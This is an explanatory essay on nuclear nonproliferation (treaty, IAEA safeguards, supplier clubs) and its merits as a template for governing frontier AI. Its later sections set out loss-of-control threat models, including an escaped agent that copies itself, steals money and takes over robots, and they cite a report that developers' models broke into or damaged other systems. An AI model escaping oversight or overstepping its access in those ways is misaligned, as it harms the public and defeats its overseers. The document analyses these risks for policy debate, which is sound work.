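# Nuclear nonproliferation as a template for governing frontier AI

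## How nuclear nonproliferation works

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to limit how many states can obtain nuclear weapons. It relies mainly on a treaty that nearly every country has joined, an international agency that inspects nuclear plants, and agreements among the countries that export nuclear equipment. Disarmament and arms control are separate efforts that deal with the weapons states already hold. In recent years, some researchers and officials have proposed a similar system for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), in which governments would control a scarce input, restrict its export and inspect whoever holds it. Whether such a system could work for AI depends on why the nuclear one works, to the extent that it does, and that explanation starts with the material inside the bomb.

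### Fissile material

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons that split further nuclei, all within about a millionth of a second. Very few substances can sustain this reaction. Weapon designers use uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and material rich enough in either, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, is usually called fissile material.

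Neither highly enriched uranium nor plutonium can simply be mined. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and only 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by a mass difference of little more than 1 percent. Most plants today spin uranium gas in centrifuges. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 very slightly, so the gas has to pass through a long series of them. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and the operator must then dissolve the spent fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Spent fuel is so radioactive that workers do this by remote control behind heavy shielding.

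The Hiroshima bomb illustrates how much the time needed to build a weapon depends on producing the fissile material. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, estimated that the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had made about 67 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by 14 July 1945, only about 3 kilograms more than the bomb contained. Oak Ridge had been shipping the uranium in batches for about a year. The bomb's other components had already been built and tested, and the Los Alamos laboratory then shaped the last pieces of uranium in nine days or less.

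Reprocessing looks less difficult once a state has a reactor. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study which concluded that a crude plant could be running four to six months after construction began and could produce its first 10 kilograms of plutonium about a week later. The main protection against such a state extracting plutonium is monitoring of its spent fuel.

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, and those who hold the material can deny it to others. Most nonproliferation policy is an attempt to exploit these two facts.

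### The 1968 treaty

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international ownership. The plan failed, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) did not open for signature until 1 July 1968. The treaty took effect in 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

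The treaty divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. A country that first tested a bomb after that date cannot join as a nuclear-weapon state, even if it is a nuclear power in fact.

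Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping any other state make them. Article II bars all other parties from receiving nuclear weapons, making them or seeking help to make them. Article III requires these parties to accept inspection of all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

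Two features of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty later caused trouble. First, it does not forbid states to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for peaceful purposes under inspection, and Iran and Western governments have argued over that permission for more than two decades. Second, Article X lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if, by its own judgment, "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

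The treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The five nuclear-weapon states have volunteered some of their plants for inspection, and in 2024 inspectors drew conclusions only about "selected facilities" there, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Some governments disliked the arrangement from the start. A 1968 IAEA bulletin lists Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia as voting against the treaty at the United Nations, and France, India, Argentina and Brazil among the 21 that abstained. France, Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s, but India never has.

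### Safeguards, step by step

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, carries out the inspections. It uses accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called safeguards, to check that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors have no power to stop a diversion, but they aim to detect one early enough for governments to act and to deter states from cheating by making them expect to be caught.

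A state begins by negotiating an agreement with the IAEA and declaring its nuclear material and plants. It also gives the agency the design of each plant, including the layout and the quantity, location and flow of nuclear material. For a new plant, it must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors use this information to choose where to measure, and later visit the site to confirm that the plant matches the design.

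Then comes bookkeeping, which the IAEA (2014) described as the core of the whole system. The state divides its plants into areas and records what enters and leaves each one. At the end of a balance period, which Heinonen (2017), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, gives as a year in most cases, the operator measures what is actually there and compares:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

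When nuclear material comes in countable pieces, such as fuel assemblies, the recorded and measured amounts should match exactly, but when it flows as liquid or powder there is always some difference, because every measurement carries an error. The error grows with the size of the plant. Cochran used reprocessing as an example. Spent fuel from an ordinary power reactor is about 1 percent plutonium, so a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes a year handles about 800 kilograms of plutonium. The unexplained difference in such plants is 0.5 to 1 percent, or 4 to 8 kilograms a year. Some commercial plants are ten times as large, and he estimated that a state could take enough plutonium for a weapon from one of these in about a month without the loss showing up in the accounts.

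Inspectors therefore check the accounts against physical evidence. They seal containers and put cameras over storage ponds to detect whether anyone has moved measured material between visits. On a visit, they compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items, measure a sample of them and send some material to a laboratory. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* lists tricks they have to allow for. For example, a state might borrow material from another plant during an inspection or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies.

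Because inspectors check only a sample, a state that cheats may escape detection. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA said it designed sampling plans around a detection probability of 90 percent for "high" and 20 percent for "low", and usually kept the false-alarm rate to 5 percent or less. A broken seal, a refusal of access or a large enough discrepancy in the nuclear material accounts counts as a possible anomaly. If the state cannot explain it, the matter can go to the agency's Board of Governors and from there to the United Nations Security Council.

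### How much, and how often

A gap is large enough if it reaches a significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot exclude the possibility that someone could make a nuclear explosive. That amount is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 content for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 content for uranium below that enrichment level.

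These amounts govern inspections in two ways. For each balance period, the agency must be able to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing, even a little at a time. It must also detect an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes the whole amount at once. The deadline for doing so depends on how quickly the state could turn the material into bomb components. The agency's worst-case estimates of that time assume that the state has already built every workshop it needs and tested all the other parts of the weapon. The table lists those estimates beside the detection goals from the 2001 edition, which set the interval between inspections.

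| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert to bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or other unirradiated compound | same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside spent fuel | same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

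A store of separated plutonium requires a check every month, and a store of fresh power-reactor fuel requires one every year. The longer intervals apply to states in which the agency has broader confidence.

Critics object to both the IAEA's significant quantities and its detection times. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the significant quantity is often misread as the minimum needed for a bomb. The United States Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the agency adopted that value, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and because it is chronically short of money, the figure has become a political issue among its members. Cochran wanted the values for weapon-usable material cut by a factor of about eight. By his group's estimate, designers of low skill could get a Nagasaki-sized explosion of 20 kilotons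 from 6 kilograms of plutonium, and highly skilled ones from 3. He also thought it odd to allow a month to detect a theft when a state could exploit the material in ten days, and he doubted that even a prompt alarm would leave time for diplomacy. The 8- and 25-kilogram values are planning figures rather than physical constants, and member states have left them in place for decades partly because better ones would cost more.

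### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The checks described so far test whether a state's declaration is correct. Iraq showed that this is not enough. It was a party to the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium at undeclared sites, which the records of its declared material had not revealed.

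The IAEA responded in 1993 with a review called Programme 93+2, intended to let inspectors check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. Some of the new measures needed no new law. Since 1995, for example, inspectors have wiped surfaces inside enrichment plants and analysed the dust, which can reveal uranium enriched beyond the declared level. Other measures needed a state's consent, so the agency drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997 to cover them. A state that accepts it reports on far more of its nuclear activity and gives inspectors access to places outside the declared plants. If the agency reviews all its information on such a state and finds no sign of hidden nuclear material or work, it can declare that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use, and it may then reduce routine inspections.

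The protocol is voluntary, and a careful state could still hide a good deal. The physicist Marvin Miller, quoted by Cochran, calculated that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year would need less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres of floor, the size of a modest supermarket. It would also leak very little gas, because the machines run under vacuum and air seeps in.

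### The supplier clubs

Article III of the treaty also restricts exports. No party may provide nuclear material, or equipment especially designed to process or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. The treaty doesn't list this equipment, so in the early 1970s a group of exporting countries, the Zangger Committee, drew up a list. It is called the trigger list because the sale of anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

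India exposed the gap in this arrangement in May 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India called the test a peaceful explosion, and because it had never joined the treaty, the test did not violate it. The main nuclear exporters, including France, which was also outside the treaty at the time, began meeting in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

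The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 member governments. It has no treaty and no inspectors. Members agree on guidelines by consensus, and each applies them through its own export licensing. The guidelines cover specialised nuclear items and, since 1992, dual-use goods such as precision machine tools and high-strength metals. Members added the dual-use goods after it emerged how much Iraq had bought openly from foreign firms. Since 1992 they have also generally refused nuclear supplies to any state, other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, that does not accept inspection of all its nuclear material. When one member refuses a dual-use sale, it notifies the others, who are expected not to make the sale themselves. Members can waive their own rules, which weakens the system. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, they exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's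 creation.

### The record

At a news conference in March 1963, a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he feared there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4 by 1970, and that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the weapons. He was defending the test-ban talks by warning what would follow if they failed, so his figures are a loose yardstick for the success of nonproliferation, although people often cite them as a forecast that it proved wrong.

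Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, up from four in 1963. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, list the five recognised powers with India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and estimate that together they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 percent of them American or Russian. Of the five countries added since 1963, China tested its first bomb in 1964, before there was a treaty, and historians generally think Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, had a weapon by about 1967. That leaves India, Pakistan and North Korea as the lasting additions since the treaty opened for signature. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads left on their soil.

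North Korea is the worst case for the system because it built a bomb even though inspectors had found evidence that it was hiding plutonium. It joined the treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992, when the IAEA's samples soon indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. A deal with the United States froze its reactor from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in October 2006. In the more than ten years between the IAEA's discovery and the test, no government had both the means and the will to act on the evidence without unacceptable consequences.

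Scholars give the treaty only part of the credit for how few states built nuclear weapons. Many of the countries best able to build them, including West Germany and Japan, were allies under American nuclear protection and had less need for their own. The United States could also threaten to withdraw that protection, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan into abandoning weapons work. Several governments also considered building weapons but decided against it because enrichment and reprocessing were too expensive.

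The effect of sanctions is harder to judge. American laws of the 1970s cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology outside the rules, and they failed in the best-known cases, Pakistan and North Korea. But fear of sanctions may have kept other governments from ever starting a programme, and those successes go uncounted. The treaty's record, by contrast, tends to overstate its effect, because the states that did not want the bomb were the readiest to sign. Its defenders answer that inspections gave those states some assurance about their neighbours, without which more of them might have changed their minds. This cannot be tested, and most accounts conclude that both the treaty and states' own lack of interest in the bomb played a part.

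### The 2026 review conference

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. The latest four-week conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also failed to agree on one. The dispute in 2015 was over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 it was over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

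The 2026 conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement after a dispute over Iran. American and Israeli air strikes had begun a war there on 28 February, and Iran had not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, as AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported. American delegates insisted that the final document criticize Iran. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reported that Iran refused to accept this and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to submit his fourth draft for adoption. By then the drafters had also removed references to North Korea and to a successor for New START, the last treaty limiting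 American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in February.

The failure does not change any state's legal obligations, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded reporters, and inspections continue under their own agreements. She also told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume other states would keep honouring their side of the treaty even without progress on disarmament. The next review is due in 2031.

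### How a frontier AI model is made

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running an enormous quantity of text and other data through a mathematical function and adjusting the numbers inside it, billions of them or more, until its output is useful. Training takes thousands of AI chips, processors built for this kind of arithmetic, running for weeks or months in data centres. Engineers measure the amount of calculation, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The finished numbers are the model weights, which fit in a file. Running them to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, which also needs chips, though far fewer for any one user. Some companies keep their weights secret and sell access to the model. Others publish them, and anyone can download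 such an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

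## From AI as an autonomous successor to nonproliferation

Some researchers expect frontier AI to become a tool, perhaps an extremely powerful one, that people will use well or badly. Others expect an autonomous successor, an agent with its own goals that could outcompete or displace humans. Proposals to treat frontier AI like nuclear weapons appeal most to people who expect a successor. These proposals mostly concern superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

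### The argument in premises

Few advocates set out their reasoning step by step, but it comes to this:

1. AI may become an agent that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot stop.
2. A single system of this kind could do irreversible harm to the whole world.
3. Defences that start to work only after such a system is loose are unreliable.
4. Governments can watch a few builders closely, but they cannot watch many.
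5. Governments must therefore limit the number of builders, and the way to do it is to control an input that no builder can do without.

Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the three wrote together. They give reasons for most of these premises, but the policy they arrive at is more complicated.

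Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could happen slowly, as companies and armies hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, until switching it off would do too much damage. One person could also cause it on purpose by telling a capable agent without safeguards to survive and spread. Or it could happen by accident during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and so build their own replacements. They imagine a developer making 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if all those copies sped up the field only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They judge that anyone who ran such a process at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lose control of it. They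 offer no calculation for this, but argue that the safeguards are already unreliable at the first step and that nobody can safely rehearse the later ones.

Later reporting supports half of the premise. *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, an October 2026 article by 龙 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into or damaged the systems of other companies or of their own developers, even when the models "knew" that they should not. These models acted against their developers' intentions, but the developers could still switch them off.

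Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything that mattered. They regard deception by AI systems, which researchers have already observed to some degree, as an engineering problem. Their argument is strongest against a slow loss of control, in which people must choose to hand over each responsibility, though competition could lead them to choose badly. It is weaker against an intelligence recursion, which would take place inside a developer's own data centres before any customer could test the result.

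Irreversible global harm is harder to argue about because nobody has seen it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario they call simple, in which an escaped agent copies itself to scattered data centres, steals money online as North Korea's hackers do, takes over humanoid robots and uses them to spread engineered diseases. They acknowledge that such robots are still rudimentary, but the premise needs only some route to lasting disaster, and they think many are possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the risk is speculative, meaning that we do not know whether the true risk is zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They hope research can do the same for AI. The comparison is only partly apt because, unlike an asteroid's path, the chance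 that an AI escapes depends on how many people build such systems and how carefully they do so.

The two sides disagree most concretely about defence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an engineered virus would spread before anyone could develop a treatment, and that the operators of power grids and water plants often leave software flaws unrepaired for years, sometimes because the company that wrote the software has closed. Defenders have to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can run the same AI tools on their own systems first, and Google has already added language models to the tools it uses to look for flaws in open-source software. Both could be right, because the same AI might make a web browser safer and a water plant more exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that frequently updated software, such as Google's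 Chrome browser, is more resilient, and that governments should let a technology spread freely where it favours defenders. So the disagreement is about how many important systems resemble the water plant, and neither side offers a count. Almost all of this evidence is also about people using AI to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor expect stronger infrastructure to help against an escaped AI system too, but there has been no such system to test this on.

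The least controversial premise is that governments can watch a few builders but not many. Watching is not enough, though. Inspectors found evidence of North Korea's weapons programme, but no government stopped it from building a bomb. Watching a few AI developers would help only if those watching could recognise a dangerous system and were ready to stop it.

To limit the number of builders, governments need an equivalent of fissile material, an input that every builder needs and that its holders can deny to others. Data and algorithms can be copied and sent as files, so advocates focus on AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for treating advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium".

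### The tool view

If AI is a tool, the harm comes from its users, and defenses belong at the point where those users try to cause it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an attacker who uses AI to trick an employee of a large company into giving up a password. The AI scans social media profiles, picks out people who have posted personal details and writes each of them a convincing email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. The model cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so training it to refuse would block many honest users but few determined criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen orders for the materials.

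Narayanan and Kapoor set aside military AI and think the right comparison for all other AI is nuclear power. Careless reactor operators mostly harm their own country, so governments had good reason to regulate reactors at home, and nuclear power had no arms race like the one in weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to have the same reason to regulate careless uses of AI. The 1986 Chernobyl accident fits this comparison imperfectly because its fallout reached much of Europe, though the Soviet Union bore the worst of it.

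They nevertheless concede that if we view future AI as a superintelligence, nonproliferation looks like an appealing intervention, "possibly even a necessary one," since governments could monitor a handful of holders. But they dispute the expectation of superintelligence, and they also think nonproliferation is unenforceable, brittle, and likely to concentrate power.

They do not think a compromise is available, because some measures that help in one future do harm in the other. Open-weight models would spread competition and means of defence if AI is a tool, but might let loose something uncontrollable if it is not. They also refuse to settle the matter by estimating probabilities, because they see no class of similar past events and no reliable model to base the estimates on. Instead they recommend resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover. Most of the measures they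 propose, such as early-warning systems, incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers, would help in either future. They advise governments to pursue the riskier measures, including support for open-weight releases, cautiously and be ready to change course. A government that thought superintelligence was likely could accept nearly all of this reasoning and still choose nonproliferation.

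### Misuse by a new holder and loss of control by any holder

Advocates and critics therefore both tend to accept too readily that, if an AI might escape, only a short list of builders should be permitted.

A nuclear weapon goes off when its owner decides to use it. Accidents and false alarms are possible, but a bomb does not resist being switched off. The danger therefore grows mainly with the number of governments that could decide to use one, and those that already have the bomb can reduce the danger by keeping others from getting it. Nonproliferation fits this danger of misuse by a new holder well. An AI system that escapes its builder's control is dangerous whoever built it, so keeping newcomers out does nothing to stop the existing holders from losing control of their own systems.

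A little arithmetic shows how far a short list would help. Suppose each of *n* builders has the same chance *p* of losing control of a system over some period, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the risk each builder runs, is 10 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the combined risk is 88 percent with twenty builders, 41 percent with five and 10 percent with one. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that some Manhattan Project physicists feared the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and that Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. If every AI builder met Compton's standard, a thousand of them together would pose a risk of about 0.3 percent. The combined risk therefore depends much more on the risk each builder runs than on the number of builders. The formula probably also understates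 the risk when there are only a few builders, because two or three closely matched rivals may take more chances than builders who are not racing anyone.

A common safety standard would still be easier to enforce with fewer developers, and any limit on everyone would need a way to find those who ignored it. Controls on chips could serve that purpose. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the recognised nuclear powers from compulsory inspection, and that exemption does not carry over to AI. If the fear is loss of control, inspectors would have to start with the leading developers.

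The premises about an escaping AI lead more naturally to restraint on everyone, and some campaigners draw that conclusion. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. A ban would make no exception for a licensed few. Hendrycks and colleagues think even a more modest halt, triggered when a model shows dangerous abilities, would fail. They argue that armed forces want those abilities, and that without a way to verify the halt, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on.

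People can favour nonproliferation because they fear terrorists, even if they don't expect an autonomous successor. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They believe a similar group could do far worse with an AI that explained how to make a lethal pathogen, obtain the materials and spread it. In this scenario the AI does just what its user wants. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that information about biological weapons is already online and that existing controls on dangerous materials would work equally well against terrorists with AI. The Aum Shinrikyo case doesn't settle the disagreement, because better advice might have raised the death toll, or the cult might still have failed at the practical work of making and spreading the agent.

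Fear of a military rival can also lead to nonproliferation. A government that sees AI as an ordinary but valuable technology may want to deny it to an enemy, as governments have long done with machine tools and aircraft engines. This argument is about misuse by a new holder and does not depend on whether AI might escape.

### Sabotage for great powers, nonproliferation for the rest

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about both misuse and loss of control. They reserve nonproliferation for rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, because threats may not deter them. Nonproliferation has three parts: knowing where AI chips are, guarding model weights against theft, and having AI companies detect and block malicious users. To restrain the great powers, they rely instead on the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They modelled the name on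 mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower knew that a nuclear attack would bring one in return.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is the idea that the threat of sabotage should deter states from racing to build a superintelligence. If a state loses control of such a system, every state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may become strong enough to dominate the others. Its rivals have reason to stop the project in both cases, so they need not agree on whether AI will become autonomous. They could begin with spying, then use insiders or hackers to covertly spoil a training run, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no state can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that one deep underground could take three to five times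 as long to build. They believe this deterrence already exists between the United States and China.

They do not assume the standoff will stay stable on its own, so they want states to tell each other which actions would provoke which responses. That way, nobody would mistake a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, which would let rivals distinguish a threatening project from one that only runs consumer services. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand those inspections. They see the standoff as a way to gain time and do not expect it to last for decades.

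The comparison with mutual assured destruction makes the scheme look more reliable than it is. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody could miss, and missiles hidden in submarines made retaliation close to certain. AI sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds, and outsiders may be unable to tell when that is about to happen. If the saboteurs underestimate their rival's progress or security, they fail, and they may not get another chance. A closer nuclear precedent is the preventive attack on a weapons programme. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered one against China in the early 1960s, and that the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iran's enrichment plant. More recently, an attack made inspection harder when Iran shut inspectors out of the sites that the United States had bombed. That is one case, and Iran is much weaker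 than China or the United States.

Their division of labour is also less clear-cut than it sounds. The part of the strategy aimed at rogue actors calls on governments to stop chip smuggling, but their example is a buyer in Singapore who obtains chips legally and diverts them to China. In practice, controls they justify by the danger of terrorism would also hold back a great power.

### From OpenAI's 2023 proposal to late 2026

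Scholars had discussed an AI agency modelled on the IAEA for several years before OpenAI took up the idea. On 22 May 2023 three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Under their proposal, an international authority could inspect the systems of any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily at first, and individual governments could then make it law. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit, and each country would decide questions such as what an AI may say.

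The body that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever described would be stronger than the real IAEA, since it could restrict deployment as well as inspect, and it would not exempt the leading developers. They did not propose to limit the number of builders, but suggested that leading developers might join a single project set up by governments, or agree on how much AI capability could grow each year. They argued against trying to stop superintelligence. The cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders is growing, they wrote, so a halt would need something like global surveillance and might still fail. The same objection could apply to inspecting builders above a threshold, if the threshold gets cheaper to reach.

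The idea was back in the news in October 2026. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely that people in the industry had discussed. 龙, who summarised that report, wrote that Altman favours an international body like the IAEA to enforce safety standards. A second proposal, which he attributed to Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, would merge the main AI companies or their work into something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which would supply new models to the participating countries. In the third, the first company whose AI can improve itself would use its wealth to deprive every rival of compute and "melt" their chips. Altman called this obviously bad and said he had included it for completeness. He reportedly wants OpenAI to choose a course within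 a year, but said that the other two options need large-scale coordination and that OpenAI cannot give ground to competitors in the meantime. The account comes from people who heard him speak to staff, not from a published statement.

On 30 November, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported a further proposal by Altman and Brockman for AI laboratories to agree on limits and have safeguards in place before each step beyond them. Their reason, according to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for the development of superintelligent AI*, is that even a system built as its makers intended may be hard to control if its abilities greatly exceed human understanding. They would set the first limit by whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They suggest comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next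 piece of text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is at best a rough guide to what a model could do if it escaped. But the proposal addresses loss of control, and it would bind OpenAI as well as its rivals without restricting who may build AI.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in common limits. It says it paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September, and it cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for rules that would apply to everyone. 龙 reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia oppose stricter oversight of AI laboratories because they say it would burden new developers and let established companies capture their regulators. Anthropic has offered members of Congress a draft law that would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model that might cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill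 or seriously injure more than 50 people.

Opinion outside the industry is mixed. World leaders discussed superintelligence at the United Nations in September. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI counterpart of the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

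### Template, warning, vocabulary, wider options

Many people invoke the nuclear case without meaning to copy it, contrary to what Kozyulin's objection assumes. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorted them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and safety regulation within countries. She also examined how they use the comparison, and concluded that much of its value does not depend on AI being similar to nuclear technology.

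Some authors do treat the nuclear system as a template. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, proposes a group of countries that would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and deny essential inputs to countries outside the group. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" also follow the nuclear template, but most of the analyses that Hatz found stress the limits of such proposals. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Software changes quickly and is harder to monitor than uranium, and private companies lead its development. No event has produced agreement about the danger of AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb.

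The nuclear comparison can be useful even where a policy failed, and other authors draw warnings from such failures. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw it as a way to preserve the American lead, and Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. The philosopher Toby Ord cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would leak its main ideas, so rival teams would stay close behind and leave little time for safety work in the final stretch.

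Nuclear strategy also supplies concepts, such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines an arms race with a patent race between companies. In their model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and investment in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. But borrowed concepts can bring assumptions with them. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, for example, relies on the same confidence in retaliation that made nuclear deterrence credible.

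Finally, some historians use the period to widen the range of options people will consider. Zaidi and Dafoe show that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed the Baruch Plan and similar plans, which would have sounded naive a few years earlier. This gives today's reformers a reason to ask for more, although none of those plans succeeded.

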